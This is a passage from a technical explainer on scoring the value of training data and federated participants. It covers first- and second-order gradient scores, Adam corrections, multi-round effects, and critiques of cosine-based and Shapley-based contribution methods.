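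The scores also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, scientific papers from the Pile received by far the largest share of the credit, much more than their share of the data. The scores of general web pages were positive in the first few steps, then fell below zero and eventually settled near it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that a model learns grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, and that specialised text matters more later. They used second-order scores, but first-order scores also depend on timing because the gradients change as the model learns.

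The most practical test was to filter the data. The researchers trained the model on a random part of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored every passage against the Pile's own validation set. The second-order method gave about 16 per cent of the passages negative scores. The researchers then removed all passages with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest. With either first-order or second-order scores, the new model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss of 3.75. Influence functions gave a somewhat smaller improvement. Some removed passages were plainly of poor quality, while others may simply have differed in subject from the validation data. The result is good evidence that the sign of the score is informative, because the new model was trained from the start without the removed passages, and the scores do not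 simulate such retraining.

### Other optimisers

The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but GPT-2's training used AdamW, a version of Adam, the most common method for training large models. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to set a separate step length for each parameter, so the model doesn't move exactly against the current gradient. Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored the examples as if it did, and the filtering still worked.

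*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut distorts the scores. Within a single Adam run, scores that assumed plain gradient steps had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual changes in utility (the paper's introduction gives 0.74), while scores that took Adam's step into account had a correlation above 0.99. Scores from two separate runs, one with each optimiser, had a correlation of only about 0.11 with each other. Some of that disagreement may come from differences that any two runs would show, so the comparison within one run is better evidence about the formula.

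Their correction follows from the Taylor expansion, which holds for any small step. It multiplies $h$ by the change that an example makes to the parameters under Adam, instead of by the example's gradient. To keep the game additive, Ding and colleagues treat Adam's stored averages as fixed during each step, and they simplify Adam's update formula so that the ghost dot-product still works. Computing these scores while training GPT-2 small reduced training speed to 95 per cent of normal. In a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of 5,000 training examples and retraining the model gave an accuracy of 88.8 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent after removing a random tenth and 85.6 per cent after removing the highest-scoring tenth.

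### From examples to participants

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley score single examples, whereas a federation has to score hospitals or companies. With fixed weights, the two fit together exactly. Let participant $i$ hold the dataset $D_i$ with $m_i$ examples, and let $M$ be the number of examples in the whole group. The participant's gradient is the average over its examples and its weight is $m_i/M$, so

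$$\eta\, w_i\, a_i = \eta\, \frac{m_i}{M} \left( \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{z \in D_i} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \right) \cdot h = \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{z \in D_i} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot h .$$

Each term on the right is the score of one example in a batch that contains all participants' data. A participant's score is the sum of its examples' scores, as when Wang, Mittal and colleagues added up passage scores to compare the sources of the Pile.

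Shapley values don't always add up this way. In the earlier project worth 100 points, A and B scored 35 each. If they joined as a single player, they would bring 60 points when they came first and 90 when they came after C, for an average of 75. Merging would earn A and B a combined five points at C's expense. In an additive game, merging or splitting participants leaves the totals unchanged, so a hospital group gets the same total score whether it registers as one participant or each of its clinics registers separately.

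The equality is exact when each participant sends a single gradient. If a participant takes many local steps before reporting, its later gradients come from parameters that have moved away from $\theta_t$, so the sum over its examples only approximates its score. The score itself doesn't depend on that sum. The server uses the pseudo-gradient in place of $g_i$, and the first-order prediction still applies because the server moves the model by the weighted average of the pseudo-gradients. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a participant used Adam on its own data. A correction like that of Ding and colleagues is needed only if the server runs Adam on the averaged update.

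## What the first-order approximation leaves out

First-order scores do not discount duplicate data, because the linear approximation leaves out the curvature of the validation loss. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion accounts for this curvature.

### Redundancy

The curvature matrix $H$ of the validation loss, also called the Hessian, has one row and one column per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter increases. Including it in the expansion gives

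$$u(S) \approx \eta\, g_S \cdot h - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_S^{\top} H g_S ,$$

where $g^{\top} H g'$ is the inner product of $g$ with $H$ times $g'$. With fixed weights, the new term splits into parts for single members and parts for pairs:

$$g_S^{\top} H g_S = \sum_{i \in S} w_i^2\, g_i^{\top} H g_i + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i<j}} 2\, w_i w_j\, g_i^{\top} H g_j .$$

Participant $i$ always brings its own part with it. The part for a pair appears only when the later of the two joins, and each of them is the later one in half of all orders, so the Shapley value charges each with half. Adding up participant $i$'s own part and its halves gives

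$$\phi_i = \eta\, w_i\, a_i - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, w_i\, g_i^{\top} H g_N .$$

Wang, Mittal and colleagues derive the same formula for the examples in a training batch, with the signs reversed because they define utility as the change in loss.

Suppose participants 1 and 2 both send the gradient (1, 0) and participant 3 sends (0, 1). All weights are 1, $h$ is (1, 1), $\eta$ is 0.5 and $H$ is the identity matrix, which means that both parameters have a curvature of 1 and don't affect each other's slopes. The combined gradient $g_N$ is (2, 1), so the deduction is 0.125 times each participant's inner product with (2, 1):

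| Participant | Gradient | First-order score | Deduction | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Whichever duplicate joins first lowers the loss by 0.375. The other moves the first parameter to the value that minimizes the loss and lowers it by only 0.125 more, so each duplicate scores the average, 0.25. Participant 3 contributes 0.375 in every order. This is less than its first-order score because the loss also curves along its step, but its share of the total rises from 33 to 43 per cent. The second-order scores add up to 0.875, the exact reduction in this example, while the first-order scores add up to 1.5.

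The correction depends heavily on the step size. If $\eta$ were 0.01, the duplicates would each score 0.0099 and participant 3 would score 0.00995, a difference of half a per cent.

For GPT-2 small, $H$ would have more than $10^{16}$ entries, but a server never needs to construct it. The formula is equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \eta\, w_i\, g_i \cdot \left( h - \frac{\eta}{2} H g_N \right),$$

and the bracket is approximately the validation gradient halfway along the group's step. In the example this gradient is (0.5, 0.75), and half its inner product with each participant's gradient gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375 again. A federated server can therefore average the updates, move a copy of the model by half a step, compute the validation gradient there and score everyone with it. This takes about as much computation as first-order scoring.

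Scoring individual examples during training takes more computation, because the batch's combined gradient isn't available until the first backpropagation finishes. Wang, Mittal and colleagues run a second backpropagation, which doubles the training time. In their test on GPT-2, the second-order term reduced the average error in the predicted loss change to below 4 per cent at a learning rate of 0.0001 and below 2 per cent at 0.001.

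The added accuracy of second-order scores made little practical difference. A training passage that shared only its topic with the validation text ranked about four places higher than it did with first-order scores, and filtering the data saved no additional training steps. One reason may be that each batch held only 16 passages. Wang, Mittal and colleagues write that a passage loses value if the training set contains many copies of it, but their formula lowers its score only for copies in the same batch. Likewise, if a federated server selects two hospitals with identical data in different rounds, the formula lowers neither hospital's score.

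### Long local training

A participant that takes many local steps computes only its first gradient at the shared parameters $\theta_t$. It computes each later gradient at parameters that its own training has already changed, so the pseudo-gradient can differ from the first gradient in direction as well as length.

For a quadratic loss, Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, calculate exactly how the two differ. Let $C_i$ be the curvature matrix of participant $i$'s own loss, $\gamma$ its local learning rate and $K$ the number of local steps. Every step multiplies the participant's gradient by $I - \gamma C_i$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the total change in its parameters is the negative of

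$$\gamma \left[ I + (I - \gamma C_i) + \dots + (I - \gamma C_i)^{K-1} \right] g_i .$$

In a direction where the loss has almost no curvature, all $K$ steps are equally long and the bracket is close to $K$. In a direction with a large curvature $\lambda$, the participant soon reaches the lowest point of its loss, and the bracket stays near $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ no matter how many more steps it takes.

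If a participant takes ten local steps with $\gamma$ = 0.1, and the curvatures are 0.01 for the first parameter and 5 for the second, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes a pseudo-gradient of roughly (10, 2), leaving out the common factor $\gamma$. If $h$ is (−1, 2), its inner product with the gradient is 1, but with the pseudo-gradient it is about −6. The negative score correctly predicts that a small server step along this update would raise the validation loss. But the same records would have produced a positive score after a single local step, so the score depends on the participant's training procedure as well as its data.

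First-order scores can also count dataset size twice. In many federations, every participant makes the same number of passes over its own records, so a hospital with twice as many records takes twice as many steps. Its pseudo-gradient is about twice as long in directions with little curvature, and its averaging weight is also twice as large. Its first-order score can therefore be four times that of a smaller hospital with similar records.

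Participants with different data also drift apart, since each moves towards the lowest point of its own loss. Suppose a model has one parameter and two hospitals have equal weights. The first hospital's loss is lowest at 0, with a curvature of 1, and the second's is lowest at 10, with a curvature of 4. Their average loss is lowest at 8. If both train locally until their losses stop falling, they return 0 and 10 every round, so the averaged model stays at 5 instead of reaching 8.

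At 5, the hospitals' gradients are 5 and −20, and validation data that resemble the pooled records have a gradient of −7.5, so the inner products are −37.5 and 150. Using the pseudo-gradients, 5 and −5, gives inner products of −37.5 and 37.5. These scores add up to zero, as they should for a model that doesn't move, but the second hospital's score is three quarters lower even though training on its data would move the model in the right direction.

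Charles and Konečný show that, for quadratic losses, averaging pseudo-gradients amounts to training on a substitute loss, whose minimum may differ from that of the real loss. Larger local steps, or more of them, speed up training but move the two minima further apart, which makes the result less accurate. Their experiments showed the same trade-off in neural networks, whose losses aren't quadratic. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language-model training, where more local steps make the copies of the model diverge and their average pseudo-gradient a poorer match for the update that constant synchronisation would give.

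Long local training also makes the first-order prediction less accurate. Ten local steps in similar directions move the model up to ten times as far as one step, and the error from curvature grows with the square of that distance. The second-order term, which hardly mattered for GPT-2's short steps, may therefore be important in federated training.

### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, the server moves the model along a running average of updates instead of applying each round's averaged update directly. If the running average keeps 90 per cent of its old value each round, a new update supplies a tenth of its movement at once, another 9 per cent in the next round, and so on. A score for the current round covers only that first tenth. This doesn't change the order of participants within a round, because momentum shrinks everyone's immediate effect by the same factor. It can matter over a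 whole run, since training ends before the last updates have had their full effect.

Adam can change the order of the scores within a single round, because it shortens the steps for parameters whose gradients are usually large. Suppose the gradient is (4, 0.1) and $h$ is (1, −10). Their inner product is 3, which predicts a lower loss. If past gradients had the same sizes, Adam divides the entries by 4 and 0.1 to get (1, 1), then moves the model in the opposite direction. The inner product of (1, 1) with $h$ is −9, so the loss rises.

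Ding and colleagues found that their Adam-aware scores predicted the true one-step effects in an Adam run much better than scores based on plain gradient steps. The correlation between the Adam-aware scores and the true effects stayed above 0.96 for learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. Their faster approximation was less accurate at the very beginning of training, when its correlation with the exact Adam-aware scores was 0.75.

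They also looked for the training sentence behind a paraphrase, using a small language model and about 1,000 candidates. For close paraphrases, the original ranked about 7th on average with Adam-aware scores and 150th with plain ones. The optimiser probably doesn't fully explain the plain scores' poor result, because Wang, Mittal and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam, and in their similar test plain scores ranked the original first among 320,000 passages.

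Shapley values differed even more between optimisers when Ding and colleagues estimated them by retraining on random subsets. Values from training with plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.06 with values from training with Adam. They conclude that the value of data depends on the optimiser. However, they don't report how well two sets of estimates agree when both use Adam, and retraining estimates are known to be noisy, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

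Their data-removal tests leave a similar gap because they didn't use scores based on plain gradient descent to choose data for a model trained with Adam. They used either Adam for both scoring and retraining or plain gradient descent for both, with momentum added for retraining. In each case, removing low-scoring examples worked better than removing random ones. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites the missing comparison from earlier work on selecting fine-tuning data, in which scores that accounted for Adam's scaling consistently selected better data for models trained with Adam.

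Under Adam, past gradients keep the model moving for a while even if nobody sends an update. This movement belongs to the empty coalition, but Ding and colleagues' formula adds its effect to every example's score. An example with a gradient of zero would then get a nonzero score, which violates the null-player axiom. Subtracting the shared amount from every score would fix this without changing the order of examples within a step.

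### Effects on later rounds

An update changes the point at which everyone computes their next gradients. Suppose the server had left participant $i$ out of round $s$ without rescaling the other weights. The next round would have started from parameters shifted by $\eta w_i g_i$. Let $C^{(k)}$ be the curvature matrix of the group's training loss in round $k$. The shift changes the next combined gradient by approximately $C^{(s+1)}$ times the shift, so after that round the shift has been multiplied by $I - \eta C^{(s+1)}$. Repeating this up to the final model $\theta_T$ gives the approximate increase in the final validation loss:

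$$\eta\, w_i\, h_T \cdot \left[ (I - \eta C^{(T-1)}) \cdots (I - \eta C^{(s+1)}) \right] g_i ,$$

where $h_T$ is the validation gradient at $\theta_T$.

If the learning rate times the curvature in a direction is 0.1, each round leaves 90 per cent of the shift caused by a missing update, and about 12 per cent remains after 20 rounds. If the product is 0.001, 98 per cent remains after 20 rounds. Later training makes up for the missing update to the extent that other data provide the same information. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early text about quantum computing, which has less influence on the final model if similar texts follow.

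A sum of per-round scores gives a text full credit for the improvement it made at the time, even if later data would have produced the same improvement anyway. The formula for the final model accounts for some of this redundancy between rounds, which the second-order term misses.

Wang, Song and colleagues used this approach to measure when training data most influenced Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long time, and rose again towards the end. They also selected training batches by the cosine between their gradients and a validation gradient. Selecting batches only in the two influential periods, which made up less than half of training, worked about as well as selecting them throughout. Selecting only during the first 4 per cent of training gave about half of the benefit. These results support giving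 early rounds extra weight, but not reducing the weight steadily until the end.

Following an effect through many steps also accumulates errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single steps, reran the rest of the training and compared the actual changes in final loss with predictions. One set of predictions assumed plain gradient steps throughout, while the other followed AdamW's actual steps, including its momentum. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates, where 1 means that the predicted and actual orders are identical:

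| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient steps | AdamW's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit-recognition network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit-recognition network | $10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the optimiser improved the predictions in every case, but they could still be poor at high learning rates. They were nearly perfect when only a few steps remained. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend looking only a limited number of steps ahead. When they used the scores to select digit images for training, the best of the four horizons tested was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$.

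### Ripple Shapley

*Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds later effects to federated scores. During local training, each participant estimates how much each of its examples immediately lowers the validation loss. The server weights this estimate by the participant's share of the data to get the example's "drop". The server then calculates "ripples" by multiplying the initial change by $I - \eta C^{(k)}$ for each following round and taking the inner product with that round's validation gradient. An example's score is its drop plus its ripples up to a chosen depth.

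Summing an update's effects over a window of rounds counts lasting improvements repeatedly. If an update permanently lowers the validation loss by 0.01, its score rises by 0.01 in every round of the window, or 0.20 over 20 rounds. The scores therefore don't add up to the group's improvement, and updates near the end of training are credited over fewer rounds. Zeng and colleagues compare the resulting advantage for early participants to that of early entrants in a market, and suggest normalising the scores before paying participants.

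To save computation, the method keeps only the directions with the most curvature, 20 for each round's matrix and 50 in the set that the rounds share. Its final formula sets the ripple to zero for any part of an update outside these directions. But later training barely changes the model in directions with little curvature, so effects there should last longest. Zeng and colleagues observed that most ripples stopped changing noticeably after about 20 rounds, but this may be true only of the directions they kept, not of the whole update.

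The tests of Ripple Shapley used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the photographs of CIFAR-10, with five local passes over the data per round. A run of 100 rounds took 985 seconds on average, compared with 481 seconds for ordinary training. Three other Shapley-based methods took between 4,532 and 61,438 seconds, so Ripple Shapley was 4.6 to 62 times as fast.

The evidence for its accuracy is less direct. Zeng and colleagues used the scores to set half of each participant's averaging weight and measured the accuracy of the trained model, rather than comparing the scores with Shapley values or with the results of removing participants. They argued that numerical agreement is weak evidence of usefulness. Their model matched or beat those trained with other methods in nearly all settings, and was more than 10 per cent better on average when some examples came from classes outside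 the task. However, a server must weight an update before its ripples have occurred, and no test used the drop alone, so the ripples may have contributed little or nothing to the better accuracy.

### Trajectory Shapley Value

*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* takes a different approach, which deals with long local training more directly than with later effects. In each round the server trains a copy of the model on its validation data for as many steps as the participants take. The resulting change $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ serves as a reference. If $\Delta_S$ is the average change from the members of coalition $S$, the coalition's utility is

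$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2} ,$$

where the double bars denote length. The method computes Shapley values from this utility in each round and adds them up over the run.

A perfect match has a utility of 1, and the empty coalition, which makes no update, has a utility of 0.5. By efficiency, the participants' scores in any round therefore sum to at most 0.5. This removes the advantage of taking part early, when the loss falls fastest, but the scores no longer add up to a loss reduction. The utility also penalises long updates. An update in the reference direction but three times as long has a utility of 0.2, less than no update, even if it would lower the validation loss further.

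Despite its name, the method doesn't trace how an update affects later gradients. Its scores influence later rounds only because the server uses their running totals as averaging weights.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom the server selected ten in each of 500 rounds. In one setting, 50 participants had random samples of the images, 30 had uneven mixtures of classes and 20 had systematically wrong labels. In the other, half the participants had wrong labels. In both, the method reached higher final accuracy than ordinary averaging, leave-one-out weights and weights based on agreement with the group's average update. The comparison didn't include Shapley values computed from measured loss, so it can't separate the benefit of the validation reference from that of averaging over coalitions.

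When 20 participants mislabelled their data, all 20 ended with a weight of zero, but so did many of the honest participants with uneven data. The paper interprets the honest participants' zero weights as showing that their updates added little. The zeros could also mean that the method undervalues unusual data, since updates from a participant with only a few classes will tend to move the model in a different direction from the gradient on a validation set that contains every class. Retraining without those honest participants would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

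## Scores based on agreement with the group's own update

Every score that uses a validation gradient depends on who chose the validation data. A children's hospital and an adult hospital would each gain from validation patients like its own, so they may never agree on a common set. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), Xu, Lyu and colleagues wanted to avoid both the need for this agreement and the work of measuring coalitions. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) adds that validation data may be unavailable or may not resemble the participants' data.

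The server still has the updates, so it can replace the validation gradient $h$ with the combined update $g_N$ as the reference and give high scores to participants whose updates agree with $g_N$.

### The Shapley value of group alignment

If every participant sends the gradient on all its data, and the weights follow dataset size, $g_N$ is the gradient of the loss on the pooled training data. Replacing $h$ with $g_N$ therefore amounts to using the group's own training data as validation data. The first-order utility of a coalition, leaving out the learning rate, becomes $g_S \cdot g_N$. With fixed weights this utility is additive, so participant $i$'s Shapley value is $w_i\, g_i \cdot g_N$.

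The squared length $\lVert g_S \rVert^2$ is another plausible utility, because a coalition's update is long when its members pull in the same direction and short when they cancel each other out. This utility isn't additive. When participant $i$ joins coalition $S$, it adds

$$\lVert g_S + w_i g_i \rVert^2 - \lVert g_S \rVert^2 = w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{j \in S} w_i w_j\, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

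Each other participant $j$ comes before $i$ in half of all joining orders, which cancels the factor of two:

$$\phi_i = w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j\, g_i \cdot g_j = w_i\, g_i \cdot g_N .$$

Both utilities therefore give the same Shapley value, and the scores add up to $\lVert g_N \rVert^2$. Under the second utility, leave-one-out gives different scores because it counts each pair's term in full, while the Shapley value counts half of it.

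Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, proved the same result for investments. Their players are the assets in a portfolio, and a coalition's utility is the variance of its total return. An asset's Shapley value is then its covariance with the whole portfolio, and an asset that offsets the risk of the others gets a negative value. If the assets offset one another perfectly, every asset scores zero, however much it fluctuates by itself. Similarly, when the participants' gradients cancel out in training, the combined update is zero and so is every participant's score, even if the individual gradients are large.

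The formula is simple because the length is squared. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also consider the standard deviation, which corresponds to the unsquared length. For three uncorrelated assets with variances of 1, 4 and 9, the variance shares are 7, 29 and 64 per cent, while the Shapley values of the standard deviation give shares of about 12, 31 and 57 per cent. Merging two players into one also changes their combined score under the standard deviation, but not under the variance.

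### The self-term

The formula for $\phi_i$ has two parts. The self-term, $w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, appears because the combined update includes the participant's own, and it is never negative. The remaining sum measures how well the participant's update agrees with the others and can have either sign.

The self-term is a small share of the score when many participants agree. If ten participants with equal weights send the same gradient, it makes up a tenth of each score. If they send perpendicular gradients of equal length, it makes up the whole score. Each participant's cosine with the combined update is then $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, even though the cosine between any two participants' gradients is zero. Mini-batch noise tends to lengthen a gradient, which raises the self-term.

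A validation inner product has no self-term if the validation data are separate from the training data. If a participant sends random numbers, their inner product with $h$ will be near zero, but their inner product with $g_N$ will be positive on average.

### Length and direction

The inner product depends on an update's length and weight as well as its direction. If a participant doubles the length of its update, its agreement with the others doubles and its self-term quadruples. Rewarding length can be reasonable, since a hospital whose patients the model still diagnoses badly will send a long gradient. But an update can also be long because the participant took more local steps.

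The cosine measures only direction, so a hospital with ten records can score as high as one with ten thousand. Length still affects it indirectly, because a long update turns the combined update towards itself. If two participants with equal weights send (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a cosine of 0.71. If the second sends (0, 3) instead, its cosine rises to 0.95 and the other's falls to 0.32. To prevent this, the server has to scale all updates to the same length before averaging them. A participant that can predict the combined update can also raise its cosine by sending a similar update.

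### The cosine gradient Shapley value

Xu and colleagues built the best-known scoring method of this kind, the cosine gradient Shapley value. In each round, the server rescales every update to a common length $\Gamma$ and combines the results:

$$\hat g_i = \Gamma\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}, \qquad \hat g_N = \sum_{i \in N} r_i\, \hat g_i .$$

The weights $r_i$ come from the participants' scores in earlier rounds, not from their dataset sizes. The utility of a coalition is the cosine between its combined update and that of the whole group, $\cos(\hat g_S, \hat g_N)$. The whole group has a utility of 1, so the exact Shapley values add up to 1.

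Dividing by the length of $\hat g_S$ destroys the simple algebra of the inner product, and an exact calculation again requires all $2^n$ coalitions. Xu and colleagues avoid it by replacing the Shapley value with a single cosine per participant, $\psi_i = \cos(\hat g_i, \hat g_N)$. The server then smooths these cosines over rounds with a moving average,

$$r_i \leftarrow \alpha\, r_i + (1 - \alpha)\, \psi_i ,$$

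and divides the results by their sum. In the experiments $\alpha$ was 0.95, so each new cosine counted for little by itself. The paper sets the initial $r_i$ to zero, which would make the first combined update zero and its cosines undefined, so an implementation has to start from other values, such as equal weights.

The reward is a better or worse copy of the model. The participant with the highest score receives the full combined update. Everyone else receives an update in which the server has set the smallest entries to zero, a step known as sparsification. A participant keeps the fraction

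$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

of the entries, where tanh is a function that rises almost in a straight line from zero and levels off at 1. With $\beta = 1$, a participant whose score is 0.1 in a group whose best score is 0.4 keeps about 26 per cent of the entries. Raising $\beta$ makes the rewards more equal, and with an infinite $\beta$ everyone with a positive score receives the full update.

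This avoids putting a price on gradients, but it weakens the comparison behind the scores. Participants receive different updates, so their models drift apart and they no longer compute gradients from the same parameters. A participant's low score may then partly reflect a worse model, which it received because its earlier scores were low.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, scoring with this method took at most 0.4 times as long as training, while a Shapley method based on validation accuracy took up to about 140 times as long.

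### The error bound

Replacing the Shapley value with one cosine is a large step, and Xu and colleagues support it with a theorem. Write $\phi_i$ for the exact value and suppose that $|\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_N| \geq 1/I$ for every participant, where $I$ is a positive constant. Then, as printed,

$$\phi_i - L_i \psi_i \leq I\, \Gamma^2 ,$$

where $L_i$ is a factor that, according to the paper, the server can remove by normalising the scores.

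The printed inequality limits how far the exact value can lie above $L_i \psi_i$ but not how far below, where it often falls. If ten participants send identical updates with equal weights, each has an exact value of 0.1, a cosine of 1 and a factor of 0.29, so the approximation is 0.19 too high.

The limit is also too loose to be informative. The combined update is a weighted average of vectors of length $\Gamma$, so it can't be longer than $\Gamma$, and $|\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_N|$ can't exceed $\Gamma^2$. The assumption therefore forces $I\,\Gamma^2$ to be at least 1, the total credit of the whole group. The paper states that the error shrinks with the square of $\Gamma$, but $I$ must grow at least as fast as $\Gamma^2$ shrinks. The proof in the appendix does limit the error in both directions, relative to the size of the approximation, but this limit is again at least 100 per cent.

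Normalising the scores would remove $L_i$ only if it were the same for everyone, and it depends on the participant. Xu and colleagues offer a lemma to show that the factors are close. Its bound contains the sum

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1},$$

which they expect to fall quickly as the group grows. Each term does become small, but the number of coalitions grows too, and the sum is exactly $n/2$.

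They also tested the approximation numerically, on vectors of random numbers instead of gradients from training. Random vectors with 1,024 entries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so ten of them all have exact Shapley values near 0.1 and cosines near 0.32. A rule that gave everyone an equal share would therefore have done well too. The competing method was a sampling estimate with a permitted error of 0.1, as large as the average score of ten participants. The cosine had the smaller error, but this is weak evidence that it ranks real participants correctly.

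A further fairness theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a participant with a higher score ends up with a model that has a lower training loss. The proof requires the largest curvature of the loss to be no greater than the smallest, so the loss must be a bowl with the same curvature in every direction. Neural networks don't have such losses, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

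### Participants with wrong labels

Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with five participants who each held 600 MNIST images. Three of them had random labels on some of their images:

| Share of labels corrupted | Average score | Share of update entries set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% |

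The scores ranked the participants correctly without validation data. They add up to 0.998, so they are probably shares of a total rather than raw cosines. They also fall steeply as more labels are corrupted. The participant with 80 per cent of its labels intact scored a little under 60 per cent as much as one with clean data.

Agreement works here because the group's update points in a good direction. More than three quarters of all labels were still intact, and when the server averages the updates, the effects of correct labels add up while random errors tend to cancel out.

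Systematic errors are harder to detect. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* tested the cosine method with participants who had all shifted the ten CIFAR-10 class labels by the same rule, so their errors reinforced one another. When 20 of 100 participants did this, the method gave many honest participants weights near zero and several mislabelling participants substantial weights, including the largest. The model's accuracy fluctuated and dropped near the end of training. When half of the participants had shifted labels, the model barely improved after the first rounds. The paper proposes a competing method, and its result depends on how it implemented the cosine scores. But the failure makes sense, because the server selected only ten participants per round, so a few mislabelling participants who agreed with one another could strongly influence the reference.

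The same paper criticises the cosine gradient Shapley value for overemphasising long updates. This criticism applies only to versions that average the raw updates, because the original method first scales all updates to the same length.

### Rare data

Agreement with the group is not the same as usefulness. Suppose that ten participants have equal weights, nine of them send the gradient (1, 0) and the tenth sends (0, 1). The combined update is (0.9, 0.1). Suppose also that the model should improve equally in both directions, so that a suitable validation gradient would be (1, 1). The scores are:

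| | Each of the nine | The tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Self-term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the others | 0.08 | 0 |
| Group-alignment score, $w_i\, g_i \cdot g_N$ | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cosine with the combined update | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| Exact cosine gradient Shapley value | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| Validation score, $w_i\, g_i \cdot h$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The validation scores are equal, but each of the nine has a cosine nine times as high as the tenth participant's. The tenth participant's small positive score comes entirely from its self-term. It would get the same score if it had sent meaningless numbers perpendicular to the other updates, so the cosine can't separate a hospital with rare cases from a participant that contributes nothing.

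The tenth participant's exact Shapley value is even lower, and is in fact negative, because adding this participant to a small coalition usually turns the coalition's update away from the group's direction. A more accurate approximation of the cosine gradient Shapley value would therefore not raise such a participant's score.

The moving average makes the problem worse because the scores also serve as averaging weights. A participant with low agreement has less influence on the next combined update, so its agreement falls further. If the ten participants start with equal weights and keep sending the same directions, the formula as printed reduces the tenth participant's weight from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent in ten rounds. If the server averages shares of the total instead of raw cosines, the weight falls more slowly but still drops below 1 per cent within 60 rounds, the length of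 Xu and colleagues' MNIST runs. By then the model learns almost nothing from the only participant with that kind of data.

One of their experiments had five participants, whose datasets ranged from one digit class to all ten. The participant with all ten had examples of every digit the others held, so a low score for a participant with one digit was reasonable. The experiment didn't test what happens when a participant with few classes is the only one that has them.

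Whether 0.110 is too low depends on what the model is for. If the group wants the lowest average loss on its pooled data, the tenth participant's direction matters only a ninth as much as the other direction, and group alignment measures this correctly to first order. The score is too low if the model should serve people whom the pooled data underrepresent. A group that scores by agreement implicitly chooses the first goal, because it treats its present mixture of data as the target.

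Scores based on measured loss can have this problem too. In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that these Shapley scores undervalue "Mavericks", participants who own all or most of the examples of some class, early in training, because a model built largely from one class does badly on all the others. Later the Mavericks' scores approach everyone else's. Huang and colleagues still consider this unfair, because they think scores should be proportional to dataset size and Mavericks in their setting usually hold more data. Someone who rejects that standard needn't accept the second complaint, but the low early scores are a problem under any standard that values rare data.

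Part of the cause is the rescaling of weights within coalitions, which lets a Maverick move the model by a full step when it joins first. Another part is that a rare class has little effect on the validation loss if the validation data contain few examples of it. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) therefore computes a separate Shapley score for each class and gives more weight to classes on which the model performs badly. In a test on MNIST with 50 participants, two of them Mavericks, this method gave the Mavericks higher rewards than any other method tested.

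### Measured loss over clusters

*Rewarding the Heroes* uses "Heroes" for participants with rare and valuable data, such as a hospital with cases that no other hospital has seen. Its method, HGS-Shapley, estimates Shapley values for clusters of participants from measured losses. The server first compresses each gradient to 1,024 or 2,048 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients. It then forms about $\sqrt{n}$ clusters, adds them one at a time in 50 random orders, and measures the validation loss as each one joins.

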